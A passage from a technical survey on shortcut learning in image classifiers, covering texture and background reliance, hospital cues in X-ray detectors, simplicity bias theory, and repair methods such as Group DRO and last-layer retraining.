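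A single model with no vote could tolerate more changed labels, retaining some certified accuracy with up to 1,000 changed, or 2% of the training set. The calculations are exact for infinitely wide networks, which behave like a simpler kind of model that mathematicians can analyse. For networks of ordinary width they are approximations, which became more accurate as the network got wider. The experiments also used features from a pretrained network and assumed that the attacker had not changed the images.

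Other researchers have extended the voting method to new kinds of data, such as graphs, where the examples are linked and an attacker can add or remove the links (*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, 2026). In April 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still described partition voting as the state of the art against an attacker who inserts arbitrary pictures with arbitrary labels.

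## Classifiers that relied on textures, backgrounds and hospital markings, 2018–2025

While security researchers planted triggers in training data, other groups found that classifiers trained on ordinary data also relied on unintended cues. They showed this by changing one cue at a time or by testing the classifiers on pictures from a different source.

### Texture against shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convolutional networks recognise objects by shape or mainly by surface texture, such as fur or elephant skin. Many researchers had assumed that they used shape. These networks pass small filters across a picture and combine the results in later layers, so they seemed likely to build edges into parts and parts into whole objects.

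Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture, but possibly because the networks had never trained on such pictures. The researchers therefore made more natural-looking images in which shape and texture indicated different categories. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the textures of another, to combine 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories. One of the 1,280 resulting images has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. All four networks in the study had classified the original objects and textures correctly, so they could recognise either cue when the other didn't conflict with it.

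People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked one of 16 icons. The researchers counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and calculated the percentage that matched the shape. This was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. The percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue, although a substantial share of the images were hard for both people and networks.

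To test whether the data was responsible, the researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, so the same design could learn to use either cue. Classifying ordinary ImageNet pictures doesn't require much information about shape. A network that could only combine evidence from 9-by-9-pixel patches had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary pictures, but for only 10.0% when it was trained and tested on repainted ones.

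Texture is less clearly a shortcut than the grass behind a cow, because it is part of the object. In their 2020 paper on shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues accept that texture is an important attribute, but see a problem when networks define an object by its texture alone.

### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argued that the design of the cue-conflict experiment pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. The texture cues also contained colour and pieces of outline, so networks may have responded to those. Style transfer had spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which strengthened the texture cue. The icons that people clicked showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

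Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupts the overall outline but leaves many smaller parts intact. A 6 by 6 grid breaks up those parts too. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and the networks classified the same 800 pictures, with the people choosing from written names instead of icons.

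The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent bias towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. Modern training methods greatly reduced this reliance in ResNet-50 without changing its architecture, though some other architectures still relied heavily on local shape.

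The changes in the columns are not equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. They acknowledge that no transformation removes one kind of cue completely, and that shuffling adds block edges that could affect a network in other ways. Tests that removed two kinds of cue at once also support their conclusion. Networks did best with only shape, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

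The two designs can also lead to different conclusions about the same network. Suppose a network gives a class two points for a matching texture and one point for a matching shape, then picks the class with the most points. If a researcher removes the texture from a picture of a cat, the network still picks "cat", with one point, and accuracy doesn't fall. If the researcher puts elephant skin on the cat, the network picks "elephant" by two points to one. The first test would show that the network doesn't need texture, and the second that it gives texture more weight than shape.

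The studies also define texture and shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with many bottles as texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would treat the outlines of those bottles as local shape, and suggest that reliance on such details may explain the earlier result. Both studies are compatible with networks that depend heavily on small details, but the broader claim that networks ignore shape in general no longer looks right. The cue-conflict design is the closer match for backdoor research, because a trigger competes with an object that is still in the picture.

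The useful cues also vary with the subject of the images. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, while those trained on overhead images of land depended more on texture. A field or a residential area may have no characteristic outline, so texture can be a core feature there.

### Swapping the background

Backgrounds are a clearer case because they aren't part of the object. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) separated objects from backgrounds in ImageNet pictures and recombined them. They grouped the pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, so random guessing would get 11% right.

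Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40–50% of normal test pictures correctly. Backgrounds therefore contain a lot of information about the label, but this doesn't prove that a network trained on whole pictures uses it. To check, Xiao and colleagues made two test sets by pasting objects onto new backgrounds, which came from another picture of the same class in one set and from a random class in the other. Both sets had the same flaws from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy measured the effect of a misleading background.

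A ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes scored 89.9% with matching backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 82.3% and 76.3%. The researchers could not explain why the second network depended less on backgrounds. In preliminary tests, they found no evidence that its finer classes or larger training set was the reason.

They then searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. A single insect background could make a network classify up to 52% of the objects from other classes as insects. These worst-case figures matter if someone chooses the background on purpose. Random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 6 to 22 percentage points, depending on the network and its training data.

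More accurate networks tended to extract more information from backgrounds but were also less affected when the backgrounds changed, so progress on standard benchmarks did not come simply from exploiting backgrounds.

### The Waterbirds benchmark

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced Waterbirds so that researchers could compare networks and training methods on a dataset in which they controlled the strength of the background cue. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes how the dataset's makers cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as puffins and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". The water scenes show oceans and lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo and broadleaf forests.

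In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. In the test set, each type of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds. A classifier that looked only at the background would therefore score 95% on the training set and 50% on the test set.

Trained networks usually rely partly on the background, and their average accuracy can hide the resulting mistakes. Researchers therefore calculate accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of bird and background and report the lowest, called worst-group accuracy. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), ordinary training on the 4,795 pictures gave only 60% accuracy on the uncommon combinations.

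Waterbirds is a standard test, but a good score on it may not carry over even to similar pictures. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group while keeping the task the same. Most methods for reducing background reliance then lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy, and one lost about 34.7%. The study also tested a version of the dataset with corrected labels.

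### Pneumonia detectors at other hospitals

Similar cues arose in hospital data without anyone pasting them in. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They used 3,807 X-rays from an Indiana hospital network only to test the pneumonia detectors.

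They measured performance with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH had an AUC of 0.750 on new X-rays from NIH and 0.695 on those from Mount Sinai. One trained on Mount Sinai X-rays scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on a mixed test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part and 0.733 on the NIH part, about the same as the networks trained on each hospital alone.

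A classifier could score well on the mixed test set by recognizing which hospital an X-ray came from, because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from NIH. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH. Zech and colleagues showed that simply ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gave an AUC of 0.861. The jointly trained network's AUC fell from 0.931 on the mixed test set to 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, where recognizing the hospital did not help.

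A network could use this shortcut only if it could recognise the hospital from the X-ray. The researchers trained one to do this, and it correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal token that staff place beside the patient to mark left or right, which looked different at each hospital. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

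They then varied the strength of the shortcut by changing only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. Each of the five training sets they built had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
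| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on those from Indiana. This is stronger evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut than a fall in accuracy at a new hospital, which could have other causes, such as different patients or labels. Mount Sinai's labels, for instance, counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

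The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, which may be why neither of the networks trained at a single hospital had a statistically significant drop there. The problem can also arise within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from emergency department ones with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

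### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, many groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021) reproduced this approach by combining 408 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, gathered from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 from NIH that predated the pandemic.

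The resulting networks had an average AUC of 0.992 on new X-rays from the same sources. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, this fell to 0.76, about half the original advantage over guessing. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish data, expecting fewer problems because the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region. These networks had an AUC of 0.995 on the Spanish data and 0.70 on the first dataset. The Spanish positive and negative X-rays came from separate collections, one from a single hospital and the other from several, and covered different periods, so a network could still tell them apart.

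The team checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler models showed the same drop, so the size of the network did not explain it. Published X-rays might also show more obvious signs of disease than those of patients diagnosed with a laboratory test, but the drop remained when the team counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

To find which cues the detectors used, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, the edges of the picture, and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa, and the altered pictures reliably reversed the detectors' predictions. The generative networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but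 often changed the markers and borders too.

DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by hand to isolate the effect of single cues. They swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, and the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 for the negative one rose from about one in a million to roughly even. Only four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in positive X-rays, also raised the odds.

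Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the scanner and its settings, can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 datasets, as visible markers can. Cropping out text and tokens would not remove differences in contrast and sharpness.

More careful work produced less impressive but more consistent results. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reported AUCs between 0.79 and 0.82 on four clinical test sets, three of them from outside sources. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advised that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases. They also found that better data helped much more than new network designs. The flawed detectors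 probably did little harm to patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), his department at the University of Washington, that clinical use was rare or nonexistent.

### Four levels of decision rule

Geirhos and colleagues proposed a general account of such failures in 2020. They sort the rules a network could learn into levels, based on which tests the rules pass. The broadest level contains every possible rule, including useless ones. In their example, the task is to tell stars from moons. A rule that labels any picture with a white pixel "star" fails even on the training data, because pictures of moons contain white pixels too.

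Rules at the next level work on the training pictures, but some fail on new pictures from the same source, as when a network has memorised its examples. Rules at the third level, the shortcuts, also work on new pictures from the same source but fail under more challenging conditions. The intended rule, at the last level, works under those conditions too. The pneumonia network trained on data from both hospitals had reached the third level, since it did well on new patients from NIH and Mount Sinai but much worse on patients from Indiana.

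"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" attributes shortcuts to both the data, which must contain a cue that correlates with the label, and training, which must produce a rule that uses the cue. The paper compares shortcut learning to rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint on the walls. The apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

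In practice, what counts as a shortcut depends on which new conditions researchers test. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction the X-rays took through the body, almost as well in the other dataset as in the one they were trained on. If either is related to COVID-19 in both datasets, a detector can use it and still pass an external test. The team therefore warned that some of the remaining AUC of 0.76 could also come from shortcuts.

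Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so X-rays of the condition often show one. Zech and colleagues describe how a network that learned to detect the tube could do well at every hospital that treats patients this way, yet miss emergency patients who had not yet been treated. Testing at more hospitals might never reveal this problem.

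## Why training favours simple cues, and what can undo it, 2020–2026

A correlation in the data makes a shortcut possible, and a network can come to use it even when a core feature predicts the label just as well. One reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on the cue that needs the simplest rule. Another is that once one cue classifies most images correctly, little error remains to drive the learning of a second.

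### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they controlled how simple each cue was. They measured simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that cue alone. For example, if the cue is a single number and one class has values above 0.1 while the other has values below −0.1, one cut separates them. If the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, it takes four cuts.

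One dataset had 50 such numbers per example. Any one of them was enough to classify every example correctly, but the first needed only one cut, while the other 49 needed four each. After training networks of several designs, the researchers replaced some of the numbers with values unrelated to the label. Scrambling the first number reduced the networks to guessing, while scrambling all the other 49 had no effect on their predictions. The networks could learn the harder cues, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the easy one.

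The same thing happened with images when Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Networks can favour a simple cue even when harder ones are more accurate. In another dataset, the simple number could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each of the harder ones could predict all of them. Small networks still relied only on the simple number and scored about 95% on new data, although they scored 100% without it. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings did not change this.

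Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and two perfect cues, one needing a single cut and the other two. After training, the weights on the simpler cue are larger by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs, while those on the other cue have barely moved from their random starting values. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) noted that such work had relied on partly artificial datasets because the field had no rigorous general definition of a feature. The paper supplied one and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

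Ordinary photographs rarely produce such complete reliance on one cue. In the Waterbirds benchmark, ordinary networks still classify many of the uncommon combinations correctly, which a network that used only the background could not do. But simpler shortcuts seem to cause more trouble. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained networks on small datasets in which a shortcut matched the label 98% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 1.8% when the shortcut was the brightness of the background and 38.2% when it was a person's gender, which a network has to infer from many details of a face. The comparison is loose because the core features also differed.

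### An example with two cues

A classifier can also rely on a shortcut that is only as simple as the core feature, because the shortcut predicts the training labels better. Let the label y, the core feature c and the shortcut s each be +1 or −1. In the training images, c agrees with y 90% of the time and s always does. A linear classifier predicts the sign of the score w_c·c + w_s·s.

The margin of an image is its score multiplied by its label, so it is positive when the prediction is correct and grows as the classifier becomes more confident. Here, 90% of the images have a margin of w_s + w_c and the other 10% have a margin of w_s − w_c. The maximum-margin classifier is the one with the largest smallest margin among those whose weights satisfy w_c² + w_s² = 1. The smallest margin is 0.2 when w_s = 0.8 and w_c = 0.6, and 1 when w_s = 1 and w_c = 0. Any weight on the core feature lowers the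 smallest margin, so the maximum-margin classifier puts all its weight on the shortcut.

Gradient descent on the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) converges to this classifier in direction: the weight vector keeps growing, but the ratio of its weights approaches the maximum-margin ratio. Starting from zero, the first step gives the core feature 0.8 times as much weight as the shortcut. The core weight then levels off near ln 3, or about 1.1, where the 90% of images that push it up are balanced by the 10% that push it down (0.9e^(−w_c) = 0.1e^(w_c)). The shortcut weight grows without limit because every image pushes it up.

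The shortcut has the larger weight from the first step onwards, so it decides every prediction. If the shortcut later becomes random and agrees with the label only half the time, accuracy falls to 50%, whereas the core feature alone would have given 90%.

An imperfect shortcut can still override the core feature. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of the training images, the core feature agrees in 90%, and the two make their errors independently. The logistic loss is then lowest when each cue's weight is the log of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.9, for the shortcut and ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2, for the core feature. The classifier therefore follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree.

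This example doesn't explain simplicity bias. A maximum-margin classifier with two perfect cues would use both, because that gives a larger margin than either cue alone. The networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments ignored the harder cues, so their margins were smaller than they could have been.

### How a shortcut suppresses a harder feature

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses training when the core feature is harder to learn than the shortcut. Each example is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values are the same or different, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither value alone predicts the label, so a linear classifier can't learn the rule. The third value is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a fraction λ of examples, and the remaining values are noise.

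When a two-layer network trains on this data, the shortcut weights in each neuron first quickly line up with the neuron's effect on the output, then grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow too, but the shortcut has a large head start and soon determines almost every prediction.

In the next phase, the shortcut slows the learning of the XOR feature. The logistic loss scales each example's influence on the parameters by 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the example's margin. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. The shortcut has already given most examples large margins, so they now have almost no influence, and the XOR feature nearly stops growing even though it would fit every example.

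LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a network trained on roughly as much data as it would need to learn XOR without a shortcut approaches 100% accuracy on examples where the shortcut matches the label and 0% on the rest. The proof assumes small starting weights, large batches and new data at every step. It also assumes that λ shrinks towards zero as d grows, so the share of examples that contradict the shortcut approaches zero too. In many real datasets, that share is small but fixed.

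When a large enough fixed share of examples contradicted the shortcut, simulated networks eventually learned XOR. Some neurons specialised in it while others kept the shortcut, so the network never fully forgot the shortcut. XOR can catch up because mistakes on the contradicting examples add more to the loss as the network grows more confident, which eventually stops the shortcut from growing. In a simplified calculation for one neuron, where λ is the share of contradicting examples, the shortcut stops growing at a margin of ln((1 − λ)/λ), and the XOR feature then grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)ln((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is about 0.40 if 10% of the examples contradict the shortcut and 0.09 if 1% do, so XOR would take more than four times as long to catch up at 1%.

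### When networks abandon shortcuts

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, proposed that networks abandon shortcuts because of weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If a solution based on the shortcut needs larger parameters than one based on the core feature, weight decay should gradually push the network from the first to the second. They derived a delay proportional to

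(1/(ηκ)) · ln(V_shortcut/V_core),

where η is the step size, κ is the strength of the weight decay, and each V is the sum of the squared parameters for that solution. If V_shortcut is ten times V_core, with η = 0.001 and κ = 0.1, the expression comes to about 23,000 steps. Halving the weight decay would double it.

The derivation assumes that both solutions fit the training data perfectly, that the shortcut solution has the larger parameters, and that training reaches it first. The two-cue example violates the first assumption, because the core feature is wrong for 10% of the images. The paper is also inconsistent about the second assumption. It argues that shortcuts need large weights because they concentrate on a few inputs, but its explanation of why training finds them first requires them to have smaller weights.

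To test the theory, Truong and Truong added coloured borders to CIFAR-10 pictures, with one colour per class, and measured accuracy on pictures without borders. Accuracy was 78.2% when the border matched the class in 50% of the training pictures. It fell to 58.5% when 95% matched and to 10.2%, about the level of guessing, when all of them did. This fits the theory, but it would also follow from the simpler point that training doesn't penalise a network for using a shortcut that always works.

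Experiments on weight decay tested the theory more directly, but the results were mixed, and adjusting weight decay is not yet a dependable way to remove a shortcut. When borders matched 95% of the time, a small network's accuracy was 58–69% with weak decay and 55–58% with the intermediate decay that should have worked best. A ResNet-18 with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales the network's internal values, did perform best with intermediate decay, reaching 78.1%, compared with 73.9% with weak decay and 74.7% with strong decay. The predicted relationship between decay and delay did not appear. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% at every setting. The researchers attribute this to the size of the parameters not separating bird features from background features.

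### Group DRO

The more direct repairs give extra weight during training to images that contradict the shortcut. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) does this when the trainer knows which images those are. Earlier researchers had proposed the idea, and Sagawa, Koh and colleagues made it work for large image networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

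The trainer first sorts the images into groups by label and cue. The smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has only 56 training pictures. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures, so this group accounts for just 1.2% of the total. Group DRO instead looks for the parameters θ that minimise

max over g of L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss in group g. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group, with the weights adding up to 1. When it processes a picture from a group, it multiplies that group's weight by an amount that increases exponentially with the loss, rescales all the weights, and scales the parameter update by q_g. Groups on which the network does badly therefore gain influence.

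When the shortcut in the two-cue example agrees with the label 95% of the time, any weight on it would raise the loss in the groups where it is wrong. If the core feature is 90% reliable in every group, the worst-group loss is lowest with no weight on the shortcut and a weight of ln 9 on the core feature. The minority groups can be small, as long as each contains some examples.

Large networks can memorise even the rare pictures, which brings the training loss close to zero in every group and leaves the method with nothing to correct. The researchers solved this by strengthening the ℓ₂ penalty, which discourages large parameters and acts much like weight decay. On Waterbirds, they made it 10,000 times stronger than the usual setting. The table gives their test results for Waterbirds and for hair colour in CelebA, where gender is the shortcut.

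| Training method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual penalty | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, usual penalty | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |

The regularization penalty made ordinary training worse on the rare groups. It kept the network from fitting every training image, and errors on the rare ones raise the average loss least. Group DRO instead minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group, which shifts errors toward the common groups.

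Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy. The researchers therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of pictures in the group and C is a constant the trainer chooses. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and less for larger groups. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, though average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

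Much of the benefit comes from balancing the groups. In a separate comparison with more tuning, sampling all groups equally gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training. But on a language task in the same study, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training, while Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy by 11 percentage points.

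### Just Train Twice

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, which can be very expensive to collect. *Just Train Twice* needs group labels for at most a small validation set. It trains a first network in the ordinary way, with enough regularisation to stop it from memorising every training image, then trains a second network with extra weight on the training images the first one got wrong.

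The method works well in the 95% version of the two-cue example. The first classifier follows the shortcut, so its mistakes are exactly the 5% of images in which the shortcut is wrong. Counting each of them 19 times gives them the same total weight as the other 95%. The shortcut is then right for only half the total weight, so the second classifier ignores it. With a multiplier above 171, the second classifier would learn to predict the opposite of what the shortcut indicates. The need to choose a suitable multiplier is one reason to have a validation set with known groups.

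Real networks don't separate the images so cleanly. The first network has to learn the shortcut before the core feature, and the trainer has to stop training at the right time. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that if training stops before the network learns the shortcut, its mistakes may have little to do with the minority group. If training goes on too long, the network may memorise the training set and make no mistakes. The ordinary networks in the Group DRO study classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly, even in their worst groups.

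### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed in 2022 that a biased network may have already learned the core feature but give it too little weight. Their method is called Deep Feature Reweighting. As Delzer and Bender describe it, the trainer first trains a network in the ordinary way, then builds a smaller dataset with the same number of images from every group. The trainer uses this balanced set to refit only the last layer, which combines the network's features into a prediction. Kirichenko and colleagues used a balanced set a quarter the size of the training set and got results similar to Group DRO.

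In a balanced version of the two-cue example, the shortcut agrees with the label half the time, so its weight becomes ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The core feature is still right 90% of the time and gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. The classifier now assigns a probability of 0.9 to the class that the core feature indicates, and its accuracy returns to 90%. The original classifier also gave the core feature a weight of about 1.1, but the shortcut always outweighed it.

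Refitting the last layer fails if the earlier layers never learned the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that their simulations support the method's main assumption, because the networks developed separate groups of neurons for XOR and for the shortcut, but this happened only when enough training examples contradicted the shortcut. In the extreme case covered by their proof, the XOR feature hardly develops, so refitting would recover little. Researchers have since used the same kind of refitting to study what networks learn from images with protective perturbations.

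The balanced set should also contain only images the network hasn't trained on. If the network has memorised them, the loss is close to zero and the last layer barely changes. For this reason, Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, divided the training data, using one part to learn the features and the other to refit the classifier. The method consistently compared well with Group DRO and Just Train Twice, and the only extra setting to tune was the share of data in each part.

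### Missing labels and multiple shortcuts

All of these methods need images that contradict the shortcut, and most need someone to identify those images. Delzer and Bender tested whether Spectral Relevance Analysis could identify them automatically. It makes a heatmap of the pixels that influenced each prediction and groups images with similar heatmaps. It was reliable only for images of a coloured square on a plain background. For CelebA hair colour, it gave no usable labels. In a set of smiling and unsmiling faces where the shortcut was the opacity of a watermark, only 20% of the images it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there.

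The software sometimes found the wrong shortcut. The researchers wanted it to separate tissue slides from two hospitals, whose images had different colour casts, but it picked out slides with a black bar across them. It also grouped the CelebA faces by background colour instead of gender. Both cues appear to have become linked to the labels by chance when the researchers selected small subsets of the data.

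When data contains several shortcuts, reducing a network's reliance on one can increase its reliance on others, as Li, Evtimov and colleagues found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022). Adding a third cue to the earlier example shows how. Suppose the first shortcut always agrees with the label, a second agrees 95% of the time, and the core feature agrees 90% of the time. Ordinary training produces a classifier that follows the first shortcut. If the trainer balances the data for that shortcut alone, its weight falls to zero, but the second shortcut gets a weight of 2.9 and the core feature only 2.2. The classifier then follows the second shortcut, and its accuracy will again be 50% if both shortcuts become random.

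### Comparing the repairs on small datasets

Delzer and Bender compared five repair methods, mostly on datasets of 800 training images with only eight in each rare group. They applied every method to the same biased ResNet-18 networks and measured average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups. The table gives some of the results from runs where the methods that needed group labels had correct ones.

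| Task | Shortcut | Images in smallest training group | No repair | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 8 | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Hair colour | Gender | 8 | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue slides | Hospital's colour cast | 8 | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 93 | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

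Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) did best in six of the nine tests in the full study. It uses an image generator to alter each picture until the biased network changes its prediction. A teacher then checks whether the true class has also changed. If it hasn't, the generator has probably altered only the shortcut, and CFKD adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label. On a second version of the tissue data, CFKD did not help, and last-layer retraining did best.

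CFKD had a considerable advantage in this comparison because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data. No other method had comparable information. Bender also helped develop CFKD. The study did not include Just Train Twice, and it applied Group DRO to networks that were already biased, although Group DRO is normally used from the start of training.

Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because the study had no spare images for it. In most tests, it had to refit on 32 pictures from the original training set, and the network usually classified all of them correctly already. The follicle data had 93 pictures per group, of which the network initially classified only 81.6% correctly, and the method raised average group accuracy by 10 percentage points. The low scores elsewhere are therefore due more to the shortage of data than to the method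 itself.

The researchers also had trouble choosing between versions of a repaired network, because the validation sets usually had only two images from each rare group. One changed prediction moved a group's accuracy by 50 percentage points. Some methods did better with the software's imperfect group labels than with the correct ones, which the researchers attributed to noise from the small validation sets.

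When the shortcut matches the label in every training image, the rare groups are empty, so neither Group DRO nor last-layer retraining can work from the training data alone. In its developers' tests, CFKD still reduced the bias in this case because it generates the missing images itself.

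## Perturbations meant to make images useless for training, 2019–2026

If someone protecting a set of images alters every one before release, they can add a shortcut that always matches the label, so the trainer has no images where the two don't match. From 2019, researchers developed ways to do this with changes too small for people to notice, though the earliest methods were not designed to create shortcuts. A network trained on the altered images classifies them almost perfectly, but on ordinary photographs it does little better than guessing, and sometimes worse.

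### A noise generator and an imaginary classifier

In *Learning to Confuse* (2019), Feng, Cai and Zhou considered an organisation that agrees to release data for peer assessment or academic research but doesn't want the recipient to build a good model from it. The organisation controls all the data, so it can alter every image, whereas most earlier poisoning research assumed an attacker could alter only a few.

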